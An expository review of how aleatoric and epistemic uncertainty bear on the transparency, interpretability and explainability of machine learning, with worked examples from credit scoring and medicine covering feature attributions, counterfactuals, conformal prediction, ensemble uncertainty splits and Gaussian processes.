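# How types of uncertainty bear on the transparency, interpretability and explainability of machine learning

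## Transparency, interpretability, explainability and the uncertainties they meet

Machine learning fits a model to examples to predict outcomes for new cases. Many such models are too complicated for a person to follow, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to make them understandable. Uncertainty quantification, a separate field, studies how uncertain a prediction is and where the uncertainty comes from. Both fields are relevant when someone explains a prediction that may be wrong. The explanation may also be wrong, or it may describe the model correctly but mislead about the world.

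A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment of her credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Explaining Credit Scores*, by Langenbucher and Bauer, reports that when she asked the company for her score, the one she received reflected excellent creditworthiness. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand and challenge. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

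Suppose the company had answered with a list of reasons: a short credit history and two late payments. The late payments might belong to somebody else with the same name. Even if the file is correct, nobody can know whether a person with that history will pay her phone bill, because some do and others do not. The company may have fitted its model to so few customers like her that slightly different records would have changed her score. The procedure that produced the list may produce a different one if it is run again. She may also conclude that a clean record would get her the contract, which the list does not establish. Correcting the file would remove only the first of these doubts.

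### Method, model and person

*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three properties. Transparency concerns the method, interpretability concerns the trained model together with data, and explainability also involves a person with knowledge of the subject and a purpose.

A method is transparent if its designer can describe and justify how it gets from training data to a model and from the model to predictions. Roscher and colleagues assess this for the form of the model, the choice of its components and the training algorithm, and they expect most methods to be only partly transparent. A kernel method, for example, predicts by measuring how similar a new case is to the training cases and adding up the results. Its formula is plain, and training leads to a single best solution that anyone can reproduce, but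 the designer's reason for choosing a particular measure of similarity may be much less clear. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights, also has a formula that can be written down, so its form is transparent whatever its size. But designers often choose the number and size of the layers by trial and error and by habit, and training can reach many different solutions, so two runs on the same data may produce different models whose predictions have different explanations.

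Interpretability is the ability to express properties of a trained model in terms a person understands. An interpretation always involves data, because it describes what the model does with one or more cases, such as which features mattered most for one applicant.

For Roscher and colleagues, an explanation answers a why-question and requires more than any number of interpretations. Someone has to combine those interpretations with knowledge of the field and the goal of the person asking. "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" and "Why did it refuse her and accept her neighbour, whose file is nearly the same?" need different answers, although the model is the same. Roscher and colleagues conclude that algorithms alone usually cannot provide explainability.

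A medical case shows how an interpretation differs from an explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) discusses a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues had described a year earlier. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. That is a correct interpretation, and anyone can understand it. Explaining the pattern requires knowing that patients with asthma got more aggressive treatment, which lowered their risk, and also knowing what the model will be used for. The pattern is harmless if the model is only used to forecast deaths under existing care, but dangerous if it is used to decide which patients to treat first, because patients with asthma would then lose the treatment that lowered their risk.

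### Other uses of the same words

This vocabulary is one of several. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions, and uses "transparency" for information about how people designed, tested and govern a system, and "interpretability" for the workings of the model itself. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why. This is nearly the reverse of Roscher and colleagues' usage, in which explainability concerns why. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies, uses "explainability"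 for all of these terms.

The main alternative among researchers is Lipton's. He treats transparency as the opposite of a black box and looks for it at three levels:

- *Simulatability* belongs to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* belongs to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
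- *Algorithmic transparency* belongs to the training procedure. One can prove, for instance, that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution.

The form of a large neural network is transparent in Roscher and colleagues' scheme, because the formula exists on paper, but the network is not simulatable in Lipton's, because nobody could work through it. Lipton's levels also give a reason not to call whole families of models interpretable, since a linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even the meaning of a readable part can depend on the rest of the model. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still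 sorts its models by Lipton's levels, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow a whole tree, but it concedes that interpretability remains an ill-defined concept.

### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages how much the prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. Because the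 number of orders is usually enormous, programs often use a sample of them. Gradient methods, which need access to the inside of the model, calculate how steeply the output would rise or fall with a tiny change in each input. For images, they show the result as a saliency map, which highlights the influential regions. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for the exact input, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

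LIME, SHAP and gradients measure different things. LIME gives a feature's average slope over a neighbourhood of the input, SHAP gives the feature's share of the difference between this prediction and a typical one, and a gradient gives the slope at a single point. The three methods can therefore assign different numbers to an applicant's income without any of the numbers being wrong, so disagreement between explanations is not always a sign of uncertainty.

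LIME's linear model is an example of a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for a complicated one. Local surrogates cover a single case and those near it, while others imitate the entire model, for example as one decision tree. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that what researchers call explanations are most often surrogates that replicate only most of the original's behaviour. In the remaining cases, the surrogate gives reasons for a decision that the original did not make. Mittelstadt describes a trade-off for local surrogates: the simpler the surrogate and the more it is meant to reveal, the smaller the region in which it holds.

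A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different prediction. The idea entered the debate on automated decisions through Wachter and colleagues' *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), with the example of an applicant whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. The European judges had this kind of answer in mind for the phone customer, too. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the basic method as a search for the input that differs least from the real one, changes few features and gets the desired prediction. Applied literally, this method often yields changes that are unrealistic or mean nothing to a person. There are also usually many counterfactuals for one case, and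 somebody has to choose among them. Langenbucher and Bauer worry that a scoring company could pick the examples that show its decisions in the best light, and that a customer without access to the model could not tell.

Counterfactual explanations can mislead people because they seem easy to act on. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her the loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She may reason that with an income of $55,000 she could save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But the suggestion was for a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $14,000 in the bank, and by then both her age and her income would be different. She is assuming that the model treats similar cases alike and never penalises extra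 income, but neither may be true of a complex model.

These explanations can be post hoc, meaning that a procedure separate from the model produces them after the fact. The alternative is to build a model that people can read as it stands, such as a short list of rules or a small tree. Rudin favours this approach wherever the stakes are high. Sokol and colleagues partly agree, because post hoc tools work with almost any model but are too independent of it to capture exactly how it decides. However, often only experts can read models that are designed to be readable. Lipton adds that post hoc methods let designers explain a model without losing predictive power, and that a linear model may match a neural network only after its features have been engineered so heavily that they no longer make sense. The choice is less clear-cut than Rudin's title suggests, but it does affect uncertainty, because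 a separate explainer is another possible source of error.

Sokol and colleagues also criticise post hoc explainers because most use only the prediction, "refused" or "accepted", and ignore any available information about the model's uncertainty. A borderline refusal and a clear one therefore get explanations that have the same form and seem equally firm.

### From data to reader

Producing and using an explanation involves four steps. Designers train a model on data, the model makes a prediction for a new case, an explainer uses the model and the case to produce an explanation, and a person reads it. *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025) attaches a source of uncertainty to each step. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (2026), a literature review by most of the same group, adds medical examples to this scheme.

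| Source | What it covers | Example from medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inaccurate, outdated or missing values, in training or in use | A faulty sensor at a patient's bedside |
| Model | The gap between the model and the real relationship it approximates | A type of model that does not suit the structure of clinical data |
| Explanation method | Simplifications, settings and random sampling in the explainer | LIME or SHAP scores that change between runs for the same patient |
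| Human | Limited knowledge, bias and misplaced confidence in the reader | A clinician with little training who reads an explanation of an unfamiliar diagnosis |

The review's search found 923 papers, 52 of them relevant, and following citations to and from those 52 added another 40. The main finding from these 92 papers is that researchers have mostly studied each source of uncertainty on its own, which is a serious gap because the sources interact. A hospital that deletes its incomplete records, or fills the gaps with bad guesses, can increase its data uncertainty. A model trained on no patients over 80 has to extrapolate for a patient of 95, and an attribution may then match the model's logic exactly but misrepresent the disease. Uncertainty also affects models that are readable by design, since a small decision tree trained on slightly different data may give different but equally plausible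 reasons.

The three properties involve different parts of the chain. Transparency covers how data became a model, including the choices and chance events in training. An interpretation also depends on the particular case and the explainer. An explanation, in Roscher and colleagues' sense, depends on the reader as well, so uncertainty from any of the four sources can affect it.

Even if the phone customer's records are completely accurate, they may leave it uncertain whether she will pay. This uncertainty has no obvious place in the table, because Förster and colleagues trace data uncertainty to defects, that is, to disagreements between the records and the world. Their scheme sorts uncertainties by where they enter, but to deal with this one it helps to sort them by whether more examples would remove them.

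### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain that distinction with two coins. Someone is certain that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the bias of the other. The best probability she can give for heads is one half for both coins. With the fair coin, her only uncertainty is due to chance. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and further tosses will not reduce it. With the other coin, she is also uncertain about its bias. This is epistemic uncertainty, and she can reduce it by tossing the coin. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the same contrast with a person who has tossed a coin a thousand times, who knows its bias far better than someone who has tossed it a handful of times but still faces just as much randomness on the next toss.

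Epistemic uncertainty can also occur when nothing is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but can remove that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

Two loan applicants can differ in the same way as the two coins. Suppose a model gives each of them a 50% chance of repaying. The bank has seen thousands of borrowers like the first applicant, and half of them repaid. It has seen nobody like the second, so that 50% mostly reflects a lack of knowledge. An attribution that explains only the number could list the same reasons for both. The difference matters a great deal when the bank can wait, pass the case to a person or look for more information, as it often can. More records of similar borrowers, for example, would help only with the second applicant. Some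 statisticians argue that the difference does not matter, since a bank that must decide today can act only on the probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this argument for forced decisions.

What counts as chance also depends on what the model's designers chose to record. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that the observed variables do not account for. If a bank records only income, borrowers who repay and borrowers who default will overlap, and collecting the incomes of more borrowers will not tell them apart within that overlap. If it also records existing debts, the two groups may separate, and some of what looked like chance disappears. But the added feature makes the model more complicated, and a more complicated model needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Hüllermeier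 and Waegeman conclude that both labels hold only for a given set of features, outcomes and candidate models. The labels also come from work on predictions, and how well they fit explanations is a separate question. Even for predictions, someone who does not know which features the designers recorded, and why, cannot tell how much of the "irreducible" uncertainty another feature would have removed.

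## How input and output uncertainty are represented

A bank's model may have the wrong figure for an applicant's income, and even with the right figure, nobody can be sure that she will repay. Doubt about the figure is input uncertainty, and doubt about repayment is output uncertainty. A program can use them only after someone writes them down in some notation. Every notation leaves something out, and any explanation of the prediction will be missing it too.

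### Uncertain inputs

Four problems can make an input uncertain, and each has a usual notation.

| Problem | Example | Usual notation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A blood pressure reading that is a few points off | A probability distribution around the reading, with a covariance matrix if several features have errors |
| Missing or imputed value | A loan form with no answer to the question about debts | A set of candidate values, with or without probabilities |
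| Outdated value | A salary that the applicant reported two years ago | An interval |
| Input unlike the training data | A patient of 95, when the training data stop at 80 | A score for how rare such inputs are in the training data |

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) argues that research on uncertainty has largely ignored missing data and data quality.

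A distribution for measurement error is usually described by its mean and standard deviation. The same standard deviation may not fit every measurement. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser light and usually have larger errors for objects further away. When several features have errors, the errors may also be related. A covariance matrix holds the variance of each error on its diagonal, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of errors moves together. Suppose a blood pressure cuff measures systolic pressure with a standard deviation of 6 points and diastolic pressure with one of 4, and a badly fitted cuff tends to push both readings the same way, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Someone who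 saw two separate error bars and assumed the errors were independent would calculate 7.2.

A mean and a covariance matrix describe values spread around one centre. They are a poor description of a credit record that is either correct or about somebody else with the same name, because the true values are then at one of two distant points and never in between. A set of candidate values can represent both this case and missing values. Many programs instead replace a missing value with a single guess, such as the average, which then looks like any other recorded value. Keeping several candidates avoids this, but a plain set does not show which ones are likely. Adding probabilities requires an assumption about why the value is missing, because people with large debts, for example, may be more inclined to leave a question about debt blank.

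An interval gives only a lower and an upper limit. Replacing it with a uniform distribution, which makes every value in between equally probable, adds information that nobody had. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a cube whose sides are between 1 and 2 metres long, so its volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres. If every length is equally probable, the volume has a 65% chance of being in the lower half of its range, but the limits alone give no reason to believe that.

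The 95-year-old patient is a different case, because the hospital may know her age exactly but be uncertain whether the model works for her. This is epistemic uncertainty that shows up in the input. One way to detect it is to estimate how densely the training data fill the region around her record. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that someone has to decide how low a density is too low, and that estimating densities itself takes a lot of data. The density estimate also doesn't measure how wrong the prediction is likely to be.

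Engineers often carry input uncertainty through to the output, which Nemani, Biggio and colleagues call uncertainty propagation in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023). One simple way is to run the model on many possible versions of the input and collect the predictions. Suppose an applicant left out her debts, which are equally likely to be nothing or £20,000, and the model gives her a 95% chance of repaying if she owes nothing and 5% if she owes £20,000. The average is 50%, which suggests she is as likely to repay as not, although asking her what she owes might be enough to change the prediction to 95% or 5%.

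### From a single label to a prediction set

The simplest output is a single label or number. A loan applicant gets the same label, "refused", whether the model gave them a 49% or a 1% chance of repaying. When the output is a number, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain that training a model to minimise squared error moves its predictions towards the average outcome for each input. The average does not show how much individual outcomes vary around it.

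A probability distribution contains more information than a single prediction. A classifier can give each class a probability, while a model that predicts a quantity can return the mean and variance of a bell curve, or several quantiles, such as the values below which 5%, 50% and 95% of outcomes should fall. Nemani and colleagues give the example of a bearing that should last another 120 ± 15 weeks, with 95% confidence. An engineer cannot tell from this interval whether such bearings wear out at different times or whether the model had too little data on them.

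A classifier's probabilities also depend on how common each class was in training. Duarte and colleagues note that they are no longer calibrated when those frequencies change. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, and the detector gives a new payment a 90% probability of fraud. If only one real payment in a hundred is fraudulent, the probability corrected with Bayes' theorem is about 8%. The bank can make this correction only if it knows how common fraud is in both the training data and real payments.

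A more basic limitation is that the same uniform distribution, 50% for heads, describes both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that ordinary Bayesian prediction does not distinguish the two, because it averages over all the biases the coin might have. The average is one half whether the coin is certain to be fair or every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

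A second-order distribution spreads probability across the candidates instead of averaging them into one. It puts all the probability on a bias of one half for the fair coin, and spreads it over the whole range for the unknown coin. Researchers often approximate this distribution with an ensemble, which is several models for the same task, and treat each model's prediction as one candidate. But someone who knows nothing about a coin still has to choose a starting distribution, and an even spread raises the same problem as in the cube example.

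Credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions with no weights attached, avoid that choice. An example is the set of every probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.9. But learning can become impossible if the set contains every conceivable prior belief. Some of those beliefs are so extreme that no finite amount of data will change them much, so the set stays as wide as it was. Someone therefore has to exclude some beliefs in advance, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that any such limit looks somewhat arbitrary.

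Conformal prediction takes another approach. The user chooses an error rate, and the method returns a set of labels that contains the true one at least as often as promised. It needs a score for how strange a combination of input and outcome is, such as one minus the model's probability for that outcome. Suppose a bank has 99 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and chooses an error rate of 5%. For a new applicant, the method works as follows:

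1. The program assumes that she will repay and calculates her score. Of the 99 past borrowers, 29 have a score at least as high. Counting the applicant herself, that makes 30 out of 100, a p-value of 0.30.
2. It then assumes that she will default. Now only 3 borrowers have a score at least as high, so the p-value is 0.04.
3. It discards every outcome with a p-value below 0.05. Only "repays" remains. At an error rate of 1%, both outcomes would have remained.

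The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The new applicant's true score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the program discards the true outcome at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

The guarantee holds only on average, however. If the sets contain the true outcome for 99% of ordinary applicants but only 60% of unusual ones, and one applicant in ten is unusual, the overall rate is still about 95%. That figure would badly mislead an unusual applicant. A set containing both outcomes also doesn't show whether borrowers like her had mixed outcomes or the training data included no borrowers like her. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe related classifiers that distinguish these cases by returning several labels where classes overlap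 and an empty set where the training data are too sparse.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

An ensemble makes it possible to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual method relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome's probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adds up the results. The unit is the bit: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The split is then:

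- Total uncertainty = the entropy of the members' average prediction
- Aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the members' own entropies
- Epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

The reasoning is that each ensemble member predicts a single set of probabilities, so its entropy reflects only chance, and any extra entropy in the averaged prediction must come from differences between the members' predictions. A member that predicts 95/5 has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.29 bits.

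| Members' predictions (repays/defaults) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 95/5, half 5/95 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Three quarters 95/5, one quarter 5/95 | 72.5/27.5 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The top two ensembles both give the applicant a 50% chance of repaying. In the first, every member predicts 50%, while in the second, half the members are nearly certain she will repay and half are nearly certain she won't. The epistemic part is also the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which is the average number of bits the outcome would reveal about which member is right. Seeing whether she repays would reveal nothing about this in the first ensemble, but would almost settle which half to believe in the second.

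Credal sets have their own uncertainty measures, which can give different results. Hüllermeier and Waegeman list one that takes the highest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty and the lowest as the aleatoric part, so the epistemic part is the difference. If the set spans probabilities from 5% to 95%, the epistemic part is 0.71 bits whether the ensemble is split evenly or three to one, because the set does not record how many members gave each probability.

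### The choice of model class and features

Uncertainty estimates also depend on which models the designer allows. Sokol and colleagues show this with a plot of two classes of points and a new point some distance from both. If the designer allows only linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line, the new point is positive with high certainty. If the designer also allows quadratic classifiers, whose boundaries can curve, some boundaries that fit the same data put the new point on the negative side.

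An ensemble of linear classifiers that are all certain of "positive" has an epistemic uncertainty of 0 bits, while an ensemble of quadratic classifiers that are each certain but evenly split between positive and negative has an epistemic uncertainty of 1 bit. Both ensembles use the same data, so the linear ensemble's confidence comes entirely from assuming that the boundary is straight. Sokol and colleagues add that linear models assign more certainty to points further from the boundary, even where there are no data.

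Uncertainty about the model class is much harder to measure, because doing so requires comparing all the classes the designer might have chosen. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that this uncertainty practically disappears for very flexible models such as neural networks, which can approximate almost any relationship. Gruber and colleagues disagree, because the argument holds only if the designer has every relevant feature and has measured it without error, which is not true in many applications.

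Adding a feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, and the change can be measured in bits. When the bank in the earlier example records only income, it has thousands of similar borrowers and all ensemble members predict 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. When it adds debts, it has hardly any borrowers like the applicant, so half the members may predict 95/5 and the other half 5/95. The total is still 1 bit, but 0.71 of it is now epistemic.

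*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the choice of model can have a similar effect, because a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Gruber and colleagues give the extreme example of a fair die, whose roll someone could predict with exact measurements of its position and rotation.

### Disputes about the split

If an unknown coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy method classifies 0.72 bits of this as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic, even though the observer knows nothing about the coin. The 0.72 figure is defensible because it is the randomness that would remain, on average, once the observer learned the bias. But an older method that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, based on how plausible each outcome is, starts with full epistemic uncertainty and no confirmed aleatoric uncertainty.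 The two methods agree only after many tosses of a fair coin, when both classify the uncertainty as aleatoric. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that such conflicts are common, and that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the entropy measure can also conflict with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data will reduce. In the paper's example, all the training data come from one region, where every outcome is a fair coin toss. In a second region, every outcome is the same, but nobody knows which. For a new case in the second region, the measure gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. More data from the first region would not reduce it, although a single case from the second would remove it.

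"Reducible" can mean reducible by some kind of data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts this but points out that the label then depends on which data someone is able to collect. For example, a bank that has only ever lent to people with jobs will not learn about unemployed applicants by lending to more people with jobs.

Young separately objects that disagreement between ensemble members may reflect how they were trained. If training leads all members to the same predictions, their disagreement disappears even when the true epistemic uncertainty is large. In Young's experiments, disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. If each member instead fits a fixed set of data perfectly, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting.

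Tests on real data also cast doubt on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the two parts were nearly always high together or low together. Some of this correlation is unavoidable with these photographs, but the paper concludes that the estimates hardly capture two different things. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy method and one other, and neither separated the two kinds. *Position* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which the aleatoric part detected inputs unlike the training data better than the epistemic part did, the opposite of what most researchers expect.

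Researchers disagree about why the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty sometimes seems to fail. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) blames the vocabulary, arguing that researchers are interested in more quantities than two terms can cover. Sale and colleagues, quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), defend the distinction and blame particular mathematical frameworks instead.

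Alamri and colleagues argue that no single measure is correct, because each follows from a choice of loss function, the rule for penalising wrong predictions. A logarithmic penalty leads to entropy, and a squared penalty leads to variance. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) sets out both versions. For the evenly divided ensemble, 29% of the uncertainty is aleatoric when measured by entropy, but 19% when measured by variance. Alamri and colleagues also add a third term for the distance between the model and reality, which normally can't be calculated because the true probabilities are unknown. The other two terms use only the members' predictions, so an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake can have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.

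The best evidence for the split comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which cases people should label next. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which choosing cases with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by total entropy, while choosing cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also accepts that the entropy-based quantities can guide data collection, even though they can be poor estimates of what researchers take them to measure. But choosing cases only requires ranking them correctly, so success at it does not show that 0.71 bits is the right figure for any one applicant.

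## What a transparent model shows about its own uncertainty

Transparency, as Roscher and colleagues use the word, concerns the method and mostly does not depend on the data. A description of the bank's method shows a regulator where uncertainty can enter and which kinds the method can represent. The regulator cannot use the description alone to calculate a figure such as 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty, because that figure belongs to one prediction by one trained ensemble.

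| Part of the description | What it discloses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed noise | Whether outcomes vary equally for all cases or more for some | Whether the assumption is true |
| Prior (the starting distribution over models) | Which models the designer considered plausible before training | How far the data narrowed them down |
| Model class | Which relationships the model can represent | Whether the real relationship is one of them |
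| Random steps in training | What would differ in another run | How much a given prediction would change |

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, note that most methods include a noise model but few can express epistemic uncertainty. A regulator who knows the method can therefore tell, without seeing any data, whether it can express epistemic uncertainty. If the bank trains one network once and uses its output as the probability of repayment, nothing in the method represents the possibility that the bank has too few records of similar borrowers.

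A transparent model's description is least informative about uncertainty in the inputs. Noise terms usually concern outcomes, and the formulas treat the features as exact. If a clerk enters an income of £300,000 instead of £30,000, the model processes it like any other, and neither its equations nor its training procedure can reveal the mistake.

### A Gaussian process and a neural network

A Gaussian process is a kernel method with a built-in uncertainty estimate. The designer chooses a noise variance σ² and a kernel *k*, which is a formula for how closely the outcomes of two cases should be related, given how similar the cases are. The variance of the prediction for a new case *x* is then

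*k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the reduction due to the data. **k** lists the kernel's values between the new case and each training case, **K** holds its values between the training cases, and **I** is the identity matrix. With a single training case and a starting variance of 1, the formula becomes 1 − *k*²/(1 + σ²). If the noise variance σ² is 0.1, a new case that closely resembles the training case (*k* = 0.9) has a variance of 0.26, while one that hardly resembles it (*k* = 0.1) has a variance of 0.99. This variance is epistemic, and adding the aleatoric noise variance of 0.1 gives the variance of the actual outcome.

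*Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) points out that the variance formula does not include the training outcomes. If two banks have borrowers with identical features and use the same settings, their models will have identical variances, even if repayment follows a clear pattern at one bank and is erratic at the other. The outcomes affect the variance only if the designer uses them to choose the settings, which is common.

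The variance depends heavily on the kernel. Karvonen and Oates show that it can be badly misleading with the Gaussian kernel, which is one of the most popular and the default in several software packages. They placed all the training data in one corner of a square and calculated the variance across the whole square. With two kernels from the Matérn family, the variance rose quickly outside the corner. With the Gaussian kernel, it stayed close to zero in a neighbouring region that contained no data.

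The reason is that the Gaussian kernel assumes an extremely smooth relationship, so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The kernel's lengthscale sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Karvonen and Oates prove a limit on the variance for one feature and no noise. If ten training points lie in an interval one lengthscale long, the variance throughout that interval is at most 0.0006 of its starting value, even if all ten are crowded at one end. Estimating the lengthscale from the data does not solve this, because it slows the fall in variance equally everywhere.

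Calculations with this kernel are also numerically unstable, so software often adds a tiny noise variance, such as 10⁻⁸ in the package GPy. A reader of the formula could mistake that number for an estimate of measurement error. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) reports that the assumptions behind a Gaussian process often make its variance far too large rather than too small.

A neural network's equations are just as easy to publish, but its training starts from random weights and includes other random steps, such as shuffling the training examples. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained several kinds of model 100 times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. One task was to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Logistic regression's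 F1 score, a measure of performance between 0 and 1, did not vary to three decimal places. The F1 score of RoBERTa, a neural language model, had a standard deviation of 0.18.

Not all networks vary this much. Yuan and Zobel list the same random steps for two networks, BART and T5, but on a set of yes-or-no questions the standard deviation was 0.21 for BART and 0.02 for T5. Knowing which steps are random is therefore not enough to tell how much a network will vary.

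A stable overall score can also hide changes in individual predictions. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained a larger version of RoBERTa with five random seeds. On the same kind of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed near 85%, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point. But two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average, so if a similar model assessed applicants, the choice of seed could decide the outcome for some of them.

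A model can be reproducible and still uncertain. Logistic regression returns the same weights every time it is trained on the same data because its training involves no randomness. Records of other borrowers would have produced other weights, and running the program again cannot show how different they would have been. Fixing the seed can also make a neural network reproducible, at least on the same machine, but this only hides how much the results vary between seeds. Bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and averages their predictions, reduces this variation instead of hiding it. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging can make any regression algorithm stable across seeds if its outputs stay within fixed limits. The drawback is that there are then many models to understand instead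 of one.

### Linear models, trees and additive models

Models that people can read show some of their uncertainty directly. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The weighted sum of an applicant's features is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting. The model gives an applicant with an income of £30,000 a 50% chance of repaying, and the log-odds rise by 1 with every extra £10,000. All the borrowers in the training data earned between £20,000 and £60,000. The middle column below shows the model's predictions. In the last column, the weight on income is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half its fitted value, and each prediction is an average over the possible weights.

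| Income | One fitted slope | Average over possible slopes |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 73% | 72% |
| £60,000 | 95% | 90% |
| £130,000 | 99.995% | 97% |

The model is most confident about the applicant on £130,000, although the bank has never lent to anyone with such an income. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) warns that such a confident error can hide a discovery, because the unusual object gets an ordinary label. The textbook recommends the Bayesian approach in the last column, which limits confidence to the probability that the slope is positive, about 98% here. But confidence still rises with income, because the line is straight whatever its slope. Neither column can show whether very high earners behave differently from everyone else.

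Neural networks can have the same fault. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data, and attributes this mainly to the use of a single set of weights. In logistic regression, unlike in these networks, anyone who reads the formula can predict the problem.

Logistic regression can also be overconfident closer to the data. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that this happens even when the logistic model is correct and there are many more cases than features. The overconfidence shrinks as the number of cases per feature grows.

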